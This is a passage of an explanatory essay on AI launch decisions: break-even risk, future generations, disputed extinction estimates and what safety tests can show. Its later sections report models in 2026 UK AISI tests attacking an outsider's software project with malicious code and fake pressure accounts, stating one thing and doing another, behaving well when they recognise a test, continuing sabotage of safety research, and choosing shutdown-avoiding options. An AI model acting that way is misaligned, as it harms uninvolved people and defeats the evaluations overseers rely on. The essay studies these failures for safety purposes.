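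In a note to the forum version of his paper, Bostrom says he had also planned an impersonal analysis, but left it for future work that "might never get done". He advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. The 97% follows from his assumptions, and he doesn't recommend that anyone accept such a risk. Häggström regards such disclaimers as too convenient and thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

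A rough calculation shows how much later generations could matter. The 8 billion people now alive have about 0.32 trillion years of life left between them, and success as Bostrom defines it would raise this to 11.2 trillion. The calculation assumes that later generations will number 8 billion at a time, that each of their years counts as much as ours, and that, if humanity survives, their lives will be the same whether or not this design is launched.

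| How long later generations would last | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Not counted | 97% |
| 1,000 years | 57% |
| 10,000 years | 12% |
| 100,000 years | 1.3% |
| 1 million years | 0.14% |

A design with a 1% chance of being unfriendly is not worth launching if humanity can expect more than about 135,000 further years. Growiec and Prettner write that natural dangers alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons might make this ten or a hundred times shorter. These estimates fall on both sides of the 135,000-year threshold.

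Ethicists have long disagreed about whether to count future people at all. On a person-affecting view, nobody is harmed by never being born, so extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues instead that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. If so, the happy lives that extinction would prevent are probably a further reason to avoid it. Anyone who gives this argument even modest weight should use a limit well below Bostrom's.

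The person-affecting count itself also has a problem. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could equally be the expected fraction of the population that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Hardly anyone would approve of that exchange. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population, but accepts that many people would see extinction as worse and want a lower limit on the risk. One reason to see it as worse is that survivors can have descendants.

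Counting future generations can also favour taking more risk. If a successful AI doubled the length of every future life, with the same number of births each year, the future would be worth twice as much, and Jones calculates that a planner who did not discount it should accept a risk of up to 50%. In the richer model, with infinite consumption and γ at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the cut-off from 7% to 3% if the AI has no effect on mortality, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the AI halves the death rate.

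Those high figures assume that this AI is the only way people will ever get longer lives. Suppose that humanity has 100,000 years ahead of it and that a safer design would double lifespans a century later. Launching now would then gain one century of doubled lives and put all the rest at risk, and the break-even probability would be 0.05%. For someone who cares about the long future, the decision therefore depends heavily on whether not launching means losing the benefits or only postponing them.

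A discount rate can exclude future generations without anyone intending it. Growiec and Prettner also work out when a planner would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction at a known date. With γ at 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, extinction would have to be at least 196 years away. At that discount rate, everything after the 196th year makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future, which matches the immediate risk their planner would accept. An analyst may have good reasons to discount at 3%, but shouldn't then claim to give full weight to people born two centuries from now.

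### Whether these values are anyone's own

Besides demanding consent, Häggström objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question crazy and reject even a 1% chance. Launching anyway, on the grounds that a formula is a better guide to their interests than their own judgment, would be paternalistic.

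This is his guess, not a survey result. People do accept small risks of death for money or convenience, and Jones's six-to-one ratio is based on that willingness. But those are risks to individuals, and the rest of the world carries on if they die. Nobody has shown that the same people would accept the same ratio for a risk to everyone at once.

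## Made-up numbers and how to decide with them

A developer who has calculated a break-even probability still has to compare it with the chance that the design will fail, which nobody can look up. In the simple model described earlier, where each year of running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10%, Jones tries yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, both of which he calls "completely made up".

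When γ is 1, the first value justifies running the AI for 40 years and the second justifies stopping at once. A year of life is worth about six years of consumption today, so a 2% risk of extinction costs as much as 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% gained. The decision switches at a hazard of 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones's formula gives these results for other hazards:

| Hazard per year | Best running time | Consumption compared with today | Total risk accepted |
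|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years | 1.2 million times | 50% |
| 1% | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.25% | 20 years | 7.4 times | 22% |
| 1.5% | 7 years | 1.9 times | 9.5% |
| 2% | None | Unchanged | 0% |

A lower hazard leads to a higher total risk, because society runs the AI for so much longer.

For someone who thinks a hazard of 1% and one of 2% are equally likely, the best plan in the same model is to run the AI for about seven and a half years, rather than for 40 years or not at all. That plan is only 0.6% better than having no AI. Stopping at once forgoes a gain of about 12% if the hazard is really 1%, but running the AI for 40 years is a bigger mistake if the hazard is really 2%, because it destroys a quarter of the value that society would have had without the AI.

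### How an example became an input

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas for slowing down AI development in the United States. One idea is that outside assessors should estimate the risk each company creates. The group says it is highly uncertain about the danger, but gives some figures "for the sake of example". In the example, the assessors expect an 18-month period between AI that can do all coding and AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation based on the assessments would reduce that chance to about 40%.

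By November, the economist Li Gan had written four papers based on the 75% figure. The first, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), is about whether a government can limit both the monthly risk and the delay to AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) is about who should give up computing power for safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers competition between companies, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) covers agreements between countries. Gan says the numbers are not estimates and also reports results for a risk of 25%.

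The warning is easier to miss in the figures Gan derives from the example. To explain the drop from 75% to 40%, Gan treats the regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. The matching parameter, 0.086116, looks like a measurement, but Gan says nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If the AI Futures Project had imagined a drop to 50% instead of 40%, the same calculation would give about 5.8% a month.

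Some of the results hardly depend on the 75%. One of Gan's policies shifts computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. This cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, or a 25% chance to 14%, removing about half of the accumulated hazard in both cases. That proportion is still informative to someone who rejects both starting figures.

The results on competition depend more heavily on the assumed numbers. Gan compares companies that race with companies that follow a common rule, and calculates how much of the difference in risk disappears if there is no prize for finishing first. Over 90% of it disappears when the full-speed risk is 75%, and 69% when it is 25%. When the risk is below about 11.8%, the model cannot explain why companies would race as fast as Gan assumes. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites as lower alternatives to the 75% have medians of 5% to 10%,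 which are below that threshold.

A result can also look robust because of how the analyst tests it. Gan finds that the minimum productivity of safety research needed to keep both of the government's promises is the same for full-speed risks of 75%, 25%, 10% and 5%, but the test lowers the permitted monthly hazard in proportion to the risk. If the permitted hazard stayed at its original level, cutting the full-speed risk to 25% would shorten the time needed for safety research with all computing power devoted to it from 17.2 months to about 10.5.

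The 75% is also for a whole industry developing AI at full speed for 18 months. It does not measure the chance that one particular design is unfriendly, so a developer could not use it for the 1% design even if it were a careful estimate.

### What people say the risk is

In September 2026, several researchers at leading AI companies publicly estimated the chance of human extinction. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it at more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

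Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists more of these estimates. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said 10% to 20%, and added that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano, without giving a number, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

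These statements are hard to compare because some are about extinction and others about loss of control, and the periods differ or are missing. Converting them to yearly hazards shows how much the period matters. If the risk is spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1.05% a year, and 20% is about 2.2%. If Hinton's range applied to the next ten years, its lower end would be close to Jones's first made-up hazard and its upper end a little above the second. In Jones's model with γ at 1, moving from the first hazard to the second changes the decision from running the AI for decades to stopping immediately. Williams's 70% in three years comes to 33% a year.

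Survey respondents at least all answer the same question. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. The question set no deadline and counted disempowerment along with extinction.

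AI Impacts, which ran the survey, asked about extreme outcomes in four ways. Its *FAQ* reports a median answer of 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on the exact wording, but all four versions raised the idea of extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that asking the question at all promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he was one of about 20,000 researchers invited and that he refused after reading the questions. Only 2,778 people, or about 14%, took the survey. If people who think the danger is far-fetched were more likely to refuse, the results are too high.

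A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked AI experts about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. They were asked to suppose first that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI still only a capable assistant, and then that it is rapid, with AI matching or beating the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

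| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The definition is precise but poorly matches the catastrophe in the launch decision. It includes disasters from which humanity would recover and excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

### How the question changes the answer

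The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier tested whether discussion would bring people's estimates closer together. Its tournament, held from June to October 2022, included experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with the median superforecaster putting the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38% and the median AI expert putting it at 3%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others.

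Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who already worried about extinction may have been more willing to spend months discussing it, which would make the experts' median too high.

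Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show which group's estimate to trust either. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups had been equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. The experts surveyed in 2026 thought that faster progress made catastrophe more likely. If they are right, both groups' 2022 estimates may have been too low, but this shared mistake doesn't explain why one group's estimate was eight times the other's.

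The institute also found that the answer format can affect an estimate far more than the choice of expert. In a survey of the public, people asked to give the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in X") gave estimates about a million times lower than people asked for a percentage. A change of that size would turn 1% into one in 100 million, which is enough to reverse almost any decision in the earlier sections.

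The odds version also came with examples of very unlikely events, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the format. One reader proposed a test in which people answering in percentages would see mostly very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and people answering in odds would see more ordinary ones, such as a die landing on five. If the odds group still gave much lower estimates, the format would be the more likely cause. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute was surprised by the size of the effect, but expected it to be weaker in the tournament because most experts there already had considered opinions and superforecasters were used to probabilities. Another reader replied that even a much weaker effect would be serious, since a thousandfold drop would reduce the AI experts' 3% to 0.003%.

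People have trouble comparing odds even when the numbers are reliable. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers think a 1 in 700 chance is higher than a 1 in 500 chance, because 700 is the larger number. It recommends expressing risks below 1% as counts out of a fixed total. A developer could describe risks of 1% and 0.1% as 10 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000. Asking each team member for the risk in two formats on different days would also help. If somebody says 1% on Monday and 1 in 50,000 on Thursday, that person has no settled credence for the developer to use.

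The choice of audience can also have a large effect. People at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a version of the 2023 survey question and gave a median of about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and the audience was self-selected, so *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* does not attribute the difference to any single cause.

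AI systems' answers vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. This is weak evidence about the risk, because language models learn from much of the same text, including reports of the surveys. A developer who got similar answers about a new design from 20 models would not have 20 independent opinions.

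### Are invented probabilities worse than none?

Some writers conclude that people should stop using such numbers to make decisions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have only their own judgment to go on when they estimate the chance of extinction by AI. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no such theory. They think a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a forecaster's judgment alone.

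They also doubt that anyone can check whether a forecaster is good at estimating very small risks. Suppose one forecaster gives every new AI design a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, and another gives every design 0.1%. If 100 designs turned out to be safe, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1. If the first forecaster was right, launching the 100 designs to get that evidence would have carried a 63% risk of catastrophe.

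Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about AI, had made a related objection in *When (Not) To Use Probabilities* (2008). He advised people who have no numerical method for estimating a probability not to turn a feeling into a number, because they usually reason better without one. Someone who calls an event a one-in-a-million chance should be able to make a million equally confident statements and be wrong about once, and hardly anybody can do that. But he allowed that writing numbers down can expose inconsistencies, such as rating a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it.

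The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends rough numbers in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), using a puzzle about breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result then has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors guess around 80%. Alexander argues that a doctor who has forgotten how common the disease is should make up a figure and do the calculation anyway. Even a guess of 5%, five times too high, gives an answer of about 30%, which is much closer to the correct 8% than 80% is.

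This is a good argument when the calculation corrects a mistake that people are known to make. One likely mistake in deciding whether to launch is ignoring the baseline, as the LessWrong commenter did in 2010, and even rough numbers make that easier to notice. But the developer has to guess almost every input, while the doctor knows how accurate the test is and has to guess only one, so the developer's result deserves less trust than the doctor's 30%.

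Alexander's *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) criticises a different way of doing without numbers, which is to conclude that advanced AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. Responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, Alexander argues that this uncertainty also means nobody knows that AI is safe.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the more practical argument that people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities when they cannot avoid a choice and doing nothing is one of the options. It bases this on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineers who warned against that launch had no large statistical trials to rely on.

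That seems right for the developer of the 1% design. If success is worth 91 points, the baseline 90 and catastrophe 0, a developer who launches because of expected value is acting as if the risk were below 1.1%, even if no one has written down an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also works against a launch, because if a 1% estimate is too unreliable to justify banning the design, it is also too unreliable to show that exposing everyone to it is acceptable. A better estimate would not settle the remaining dispute, which is whether the developer or the regulator has to prove their case.

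### Testing the decision on the 1% design

A developer can rely less on an invented number by calculating the break-even probability before asking anyone to estimate the risk, as Jones does in his richer model. People find it easier to judge whether a risk is clearly above or below 10% than to choose between 0.8% and 1.2%. Doing the calculation first also keeps anyone from adjusting the break-even probability to suit an estimate they have already announced.

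The table below shows how many points launching would gain or lose, compared with a baseline of 90, as the inputs vary.

| Value of success | 0.1% risk | 1% risk | 3% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | +0.9 | +0.1 | −1.7 | −8.1 |
| 92 | +1.9 | +1.1 | −0.8 | −7.2 |
| 100 | +9.9 | +9.0 | +7.0 | 0 |

If success is worth 100, people who put the risk of an unfriendly AI at 0.1% and people who put it at 3% should both favour the launch, so the developer doesn't need a precise estimate. If success is worth 91, the two groups should disagree about launching. The developer would then do better to look for evidence about the design, or to improve it, than to debate whether the risk is 0.9% or 1.3%.

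Changing one input at a time can mislead if the inputs tend to move together. Jones points out that AI is most likely to threaten humanity in the circumstances where it could raise living standards the most. A more capable version of the design might be worth 100 if it succeeds but have a 10% chance of being unfriendly. Launching it would be no better than the baseline, while launching a weaker version worth 92 with a 1% risk would gain about a point. An analyst who raised the value of success to 100 but left the risk at 1% would wrongly conclude that more capability makes the decision easy.

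When experts disagree, a range is more informative than a single number, but people often choose the wrong number from the middle of it. Suppose the developer thinks the risk is between 0.1% and 10%, and is as likely to be below 1% as above it. The median is 1%, but the expected value of a single launch depends on the mean. The mean is higher because the top of the range raises it far more than the bottom lowers it. If the credence is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude, the mean is about 2.1%. The design would then fail the test if success were worth 91 and barely pass if it were worth 92. In the 2023 survey, the mean was also well above the median, at 16.2% compared with 5%. Some people reject averaging over such a range and prefer rules that give more weight to the worst case.

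The developer should also allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, note that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The argument may rest on a flawed theory or model, or contain an error in the calculation. The total probability is therefore

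(chance the argument is sound) × (risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed) × (risk if it is flawed).

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument for the 1% figure is flawed, and that without it the developer would put the risk at 10%. The total risk is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. For a design with a calculated risk of 0.1%, the same assumptions give a total of about 0.6%. Lowering the calculated risk further to 0.01% would reduce the total only to about 0.5%, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The 5% and 10% are guesses too, but leaving them out means assuming that the argument cannot be wrong.

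A stated risk should also come with the assumptions behind it. Williams's 70% is conditional on nobody regulating or slowing down AI development, and the median expert's 10% by 2100 is conditional on rapid progress. Either figure would be misleading without its condition. For a design, the important assumptions include which version the developer tested, who will control it and what the developer will allow it to do. Suppose the 1% holds only if nobody retrains the design after launch. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will, and a retrained version would have an 8% chance of being unfriendly, the total risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%. If success is worth 91, the developer should not launch the design at that risk unless they can prevent the retraining.

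## What tests and safety arguments can show about a new design

Tests can replace some of the developer's guesswork with evidence. Suppose the developer of the 1% design gives it n tasks and it does nothing harmful in any of them. If its true rate of bad acts is r per task, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ. A clean record becomes less likely as the rate goes up, and at some rate its chance falls to 5%. That happens when

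(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.

For small rates, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so r is about 3/n. This is the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, after n tests without a failure. A developer needs 299 such tests to lower the bound to 1%, and about three million to lower it to one in a million.

Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, a run of 299 clean tests would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing, so it may not be 95%.

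Three million tests may still be too few. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while language models in public use answer billions a day. A system that commits one bad act per million tasks would commit about 1,000 in every billion.

### Two assumptions behind the bound

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides a case where this matters. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put eight models through simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs, which gives a bound of 1%. But those runs consisted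 of 100 scenarios repeated three times. If a model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the repeats add little information, and the bound is closer to 3%.

The tests must also resemble a random sample of the tasks the system will later perform. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a clean record across 500 runs of the same challenges. But when another of the team's experiments restarted models in the middle of an attack on an outsider, GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack. A bound of 0.6% from the first set of tests would not have predicted its behavior in the second.

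Even if both assumptions hold, the result limits the rate of bad acts per task but not the probability that the design is unfriendly, because an unfriendly design may behave well until it has a real opportunity to act badly.

### What a pass does to the 1%

The developer can revise its credence that the design is unfriendly with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 designs like this one, 1,000 are unfriendly, and every friendly design passes the whole set of tests. If 90% of the unfriendly designs also pass, the designs that pass include 900 unfriendly ones and 99,000 friendly ones, so the chance that a passing design is unfriendly is 900/99,900, or 0.90%. If only 10% of the unfriendly designs pass, that chance is 100/99,100, or 0.10%.

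The last column of this table assumes that success is worth 90.5 points and the baseline 90, which makes the break-even probability 0.55%.

| Chance that an unfriendly design passes | Credence that it is unfriendly after a pass | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00% | Hold back |
| 90% | 0.90% | Hold back |
| 50% | 0.50% | Launch, barely |
| 10% | 0.10% | Launch |
| 1% | 0.01% | Launch |

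The number of tests matters only through its effect on the first column. If an unfriendly design had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would have a 35% chance of passing ten and almost no chance of passing a hundred. But suppose that half of all unfriendly designs can recognise any test of this kind and behave well during it, while the other half always fail. Passing one test would then lower the credence that a design is unfriendly to 0.50%, and passing a million more of the same kind would not lower it further.

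Friendly designs can also fail a test because of honest mistakes. If 5% of them do, failing the weaker test, which catches 10% of unfriendly designs, raises the credence that a design is unfriendly from 1% to only about 2%, while failing the stronger test, which catches 90%, raises it to about 15%.

To estimate how many unfriendly designs a test would catch, a developer could train some systems to misbehave and run the test on them. That estimate may be too high, since systems trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than those whose bad aims arose by accident.

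### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so it might refuse 999 times and give dangerous instructions on the thousandth attempt. Testers can therefore learn more by measuring how likely a prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour than by only checking whether the model passed. Jones and colleagues call this likelihood the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

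Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and larger collections of prompts contain worse ones. The researchers found that the highest probability rises in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities seen in testing and extends it to the number of prompts expected in use.

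The researchers tried this on several versions of Anthropic's Claude. To test for misuse, they generated prompts asking how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. To test for misaligned acts, they gave one model up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as gaining power or preventing its own shutdown. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a standard bell-shaped curve to all the test results.

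| What they forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a set danger level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 20-fold | 300-fold |
| Misaligned acts: share of instructions that lead to one | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

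A few very bad forecasts account for much of the 50-fold error, since 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are the ones that lead developers to launch when they shouldn't.

An estimate with this much error can tell a developer whether a failure will happen once in a thousand uses or once in a billion, but it would not help in a close decision. The experiments also extended the pattern by a factor of 1,000 at most. The test prompts and later prompts came from the same source, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when users change what they ask. Järviniemi and colleagues cite newer work from September 2026 in which OpenAI forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating its own internal coding traffic. That should make the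 tests more like real use, at least inside the company.

### The UK tests of 2026

AISI investigated because one of its own tests had gone wrong. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models and open internet access, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

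Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. To test whether that belief explained the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident without an internet connection. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Across ten models and all versions of the summary, 42% of replays ended with the model attacking or preparing to attack.

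When the researchers paused the task and asked Mythos 5 about the situation, it usually answered correctly when the summary contained more than about four of the statements. It said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, yet it attacked when the task resumed. Five other models also gave answers that did not match their actions, though for some of them this depended on how the researchers worded the question. This mismatch is a serious problem for any test that asks a model what it would do, including the two-option questions Jones and colleagues used for misaligned acts.

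The team then ran the 100 simulated scenarios. The Mythos and Opus models come from Anthropic and the GPT models from OpenAI.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
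| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both clean records are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack where there are fewer of them. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The researchers therefore cannot say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better aims and how much from better recognition of tests.

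A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also raise the measured rate of bad behaviour. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave better if it thought the targets were real. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling that person simulated, and OpenAI has found models saying that they are in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says the test isn't real. Good behaviour is less reassuring when the model has recognised the test.

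Changing how a test is set up can also reveal failures that another kind of test would miss. AISI tested three earlier Anthropic models for sabotage of safety research and found none, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. It later tested whether newer models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never.

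### Allowing for a flawed safety argument

A developer who passes from test results to a risk of 0.1% is relying on an argument. It might say that the tests catch 90% of unfriendly designs, that the design passed, and that the risk is therefore 0.1%. Suppose the developer thinks the argument has a 90% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it were not. By the formula of Ord and colleagues from the previous section, the risk to use is

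0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%.

More than 90% of this probability comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If success is worth 91 points, the break-even probability is just under 1.1%, so a design that seemed to pass easily now barely passes.

The 10% figure is higher than the developer's original 1%, which makes sense if the flaw in the argument would also discredit the original estimate, for example if the design turned out to be able to hide its aims. If the flaw merely cancelled the evidence from the tests, the risk would go back to about 1%, and the total would be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.19%.

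Ord and colleagues say that when an argument gives a very low probability, uncertainty about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because nearly every other value is higher. They use the example of a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

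The *Castle Bravo* nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a flawed model. Its American designers understood the theory but, in applying it, neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. For an AI design, a flawed theory might concern how training shapes a system's aims, a flawed model might be a set of tests that doesn't represent real use, and a calculation error might be a bug in the software that grades the answers.

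Error rates in other fields give a rough idea of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Many errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. It is therefore not obviously too pessimistic to put the chance of a serious flaw in a long argument about a new kind of AI at 10%.

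### Why the mean risk counts

The 1.09% is the mean risk. The median is 0.1%, because the developer thinks the risk is probably 0.1%. The launch decision should use the mean. Among 1,000 developers in this position, the argument would be sound for 900, whose 0.1% risk would lead to 0.9 catastrophes on average, and unsound for 100, whose 10% risk would lead to 10. The total is 10.9 catastrophes in 1,000 launches, or 1.09%, and no developer knows which group they are in. The break-even formula also supports using the mean, because the expected value of launching, G − p(G − L), falls in a straight line as p rises. Averaging it over the possible values of p therefore gives the same result as using their mean.

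A forecaster is more tempted to rely on the median when building up the risk from a series of steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong in turn, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the others. The mean risk is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, but the median is 0.4%. The risk is below the mean in about two thirds of the combinations, but it reaches 26% in the worst one, where all six chances are 80%.

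Launching would expose everyone to a 1.6% chance of catastrophe, even though the forecaster can correctly say that the true risk is probably well below that. The chance is this high because the few bad combinations are so much worse than the rest. The median suggests that investigating which combination is real would probably reveal a risk below 1.6%, which is a reason to investigate before launching.

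The assumption that the steps are independent may also be wrong. A more capable AI might be better both at hiding its aims and at resisting shutdown. If each of the six steps independently has a 50% chance, the risk is 1.6%. If the chances are instead equally likely to be all 20% or all 80%, the mean risk is 13%. A forecaster who surveys experts can accidentally treat the steps as independent by combining one expert's answer for the first step with another's for the second, because people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others.

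### The particle-collider case

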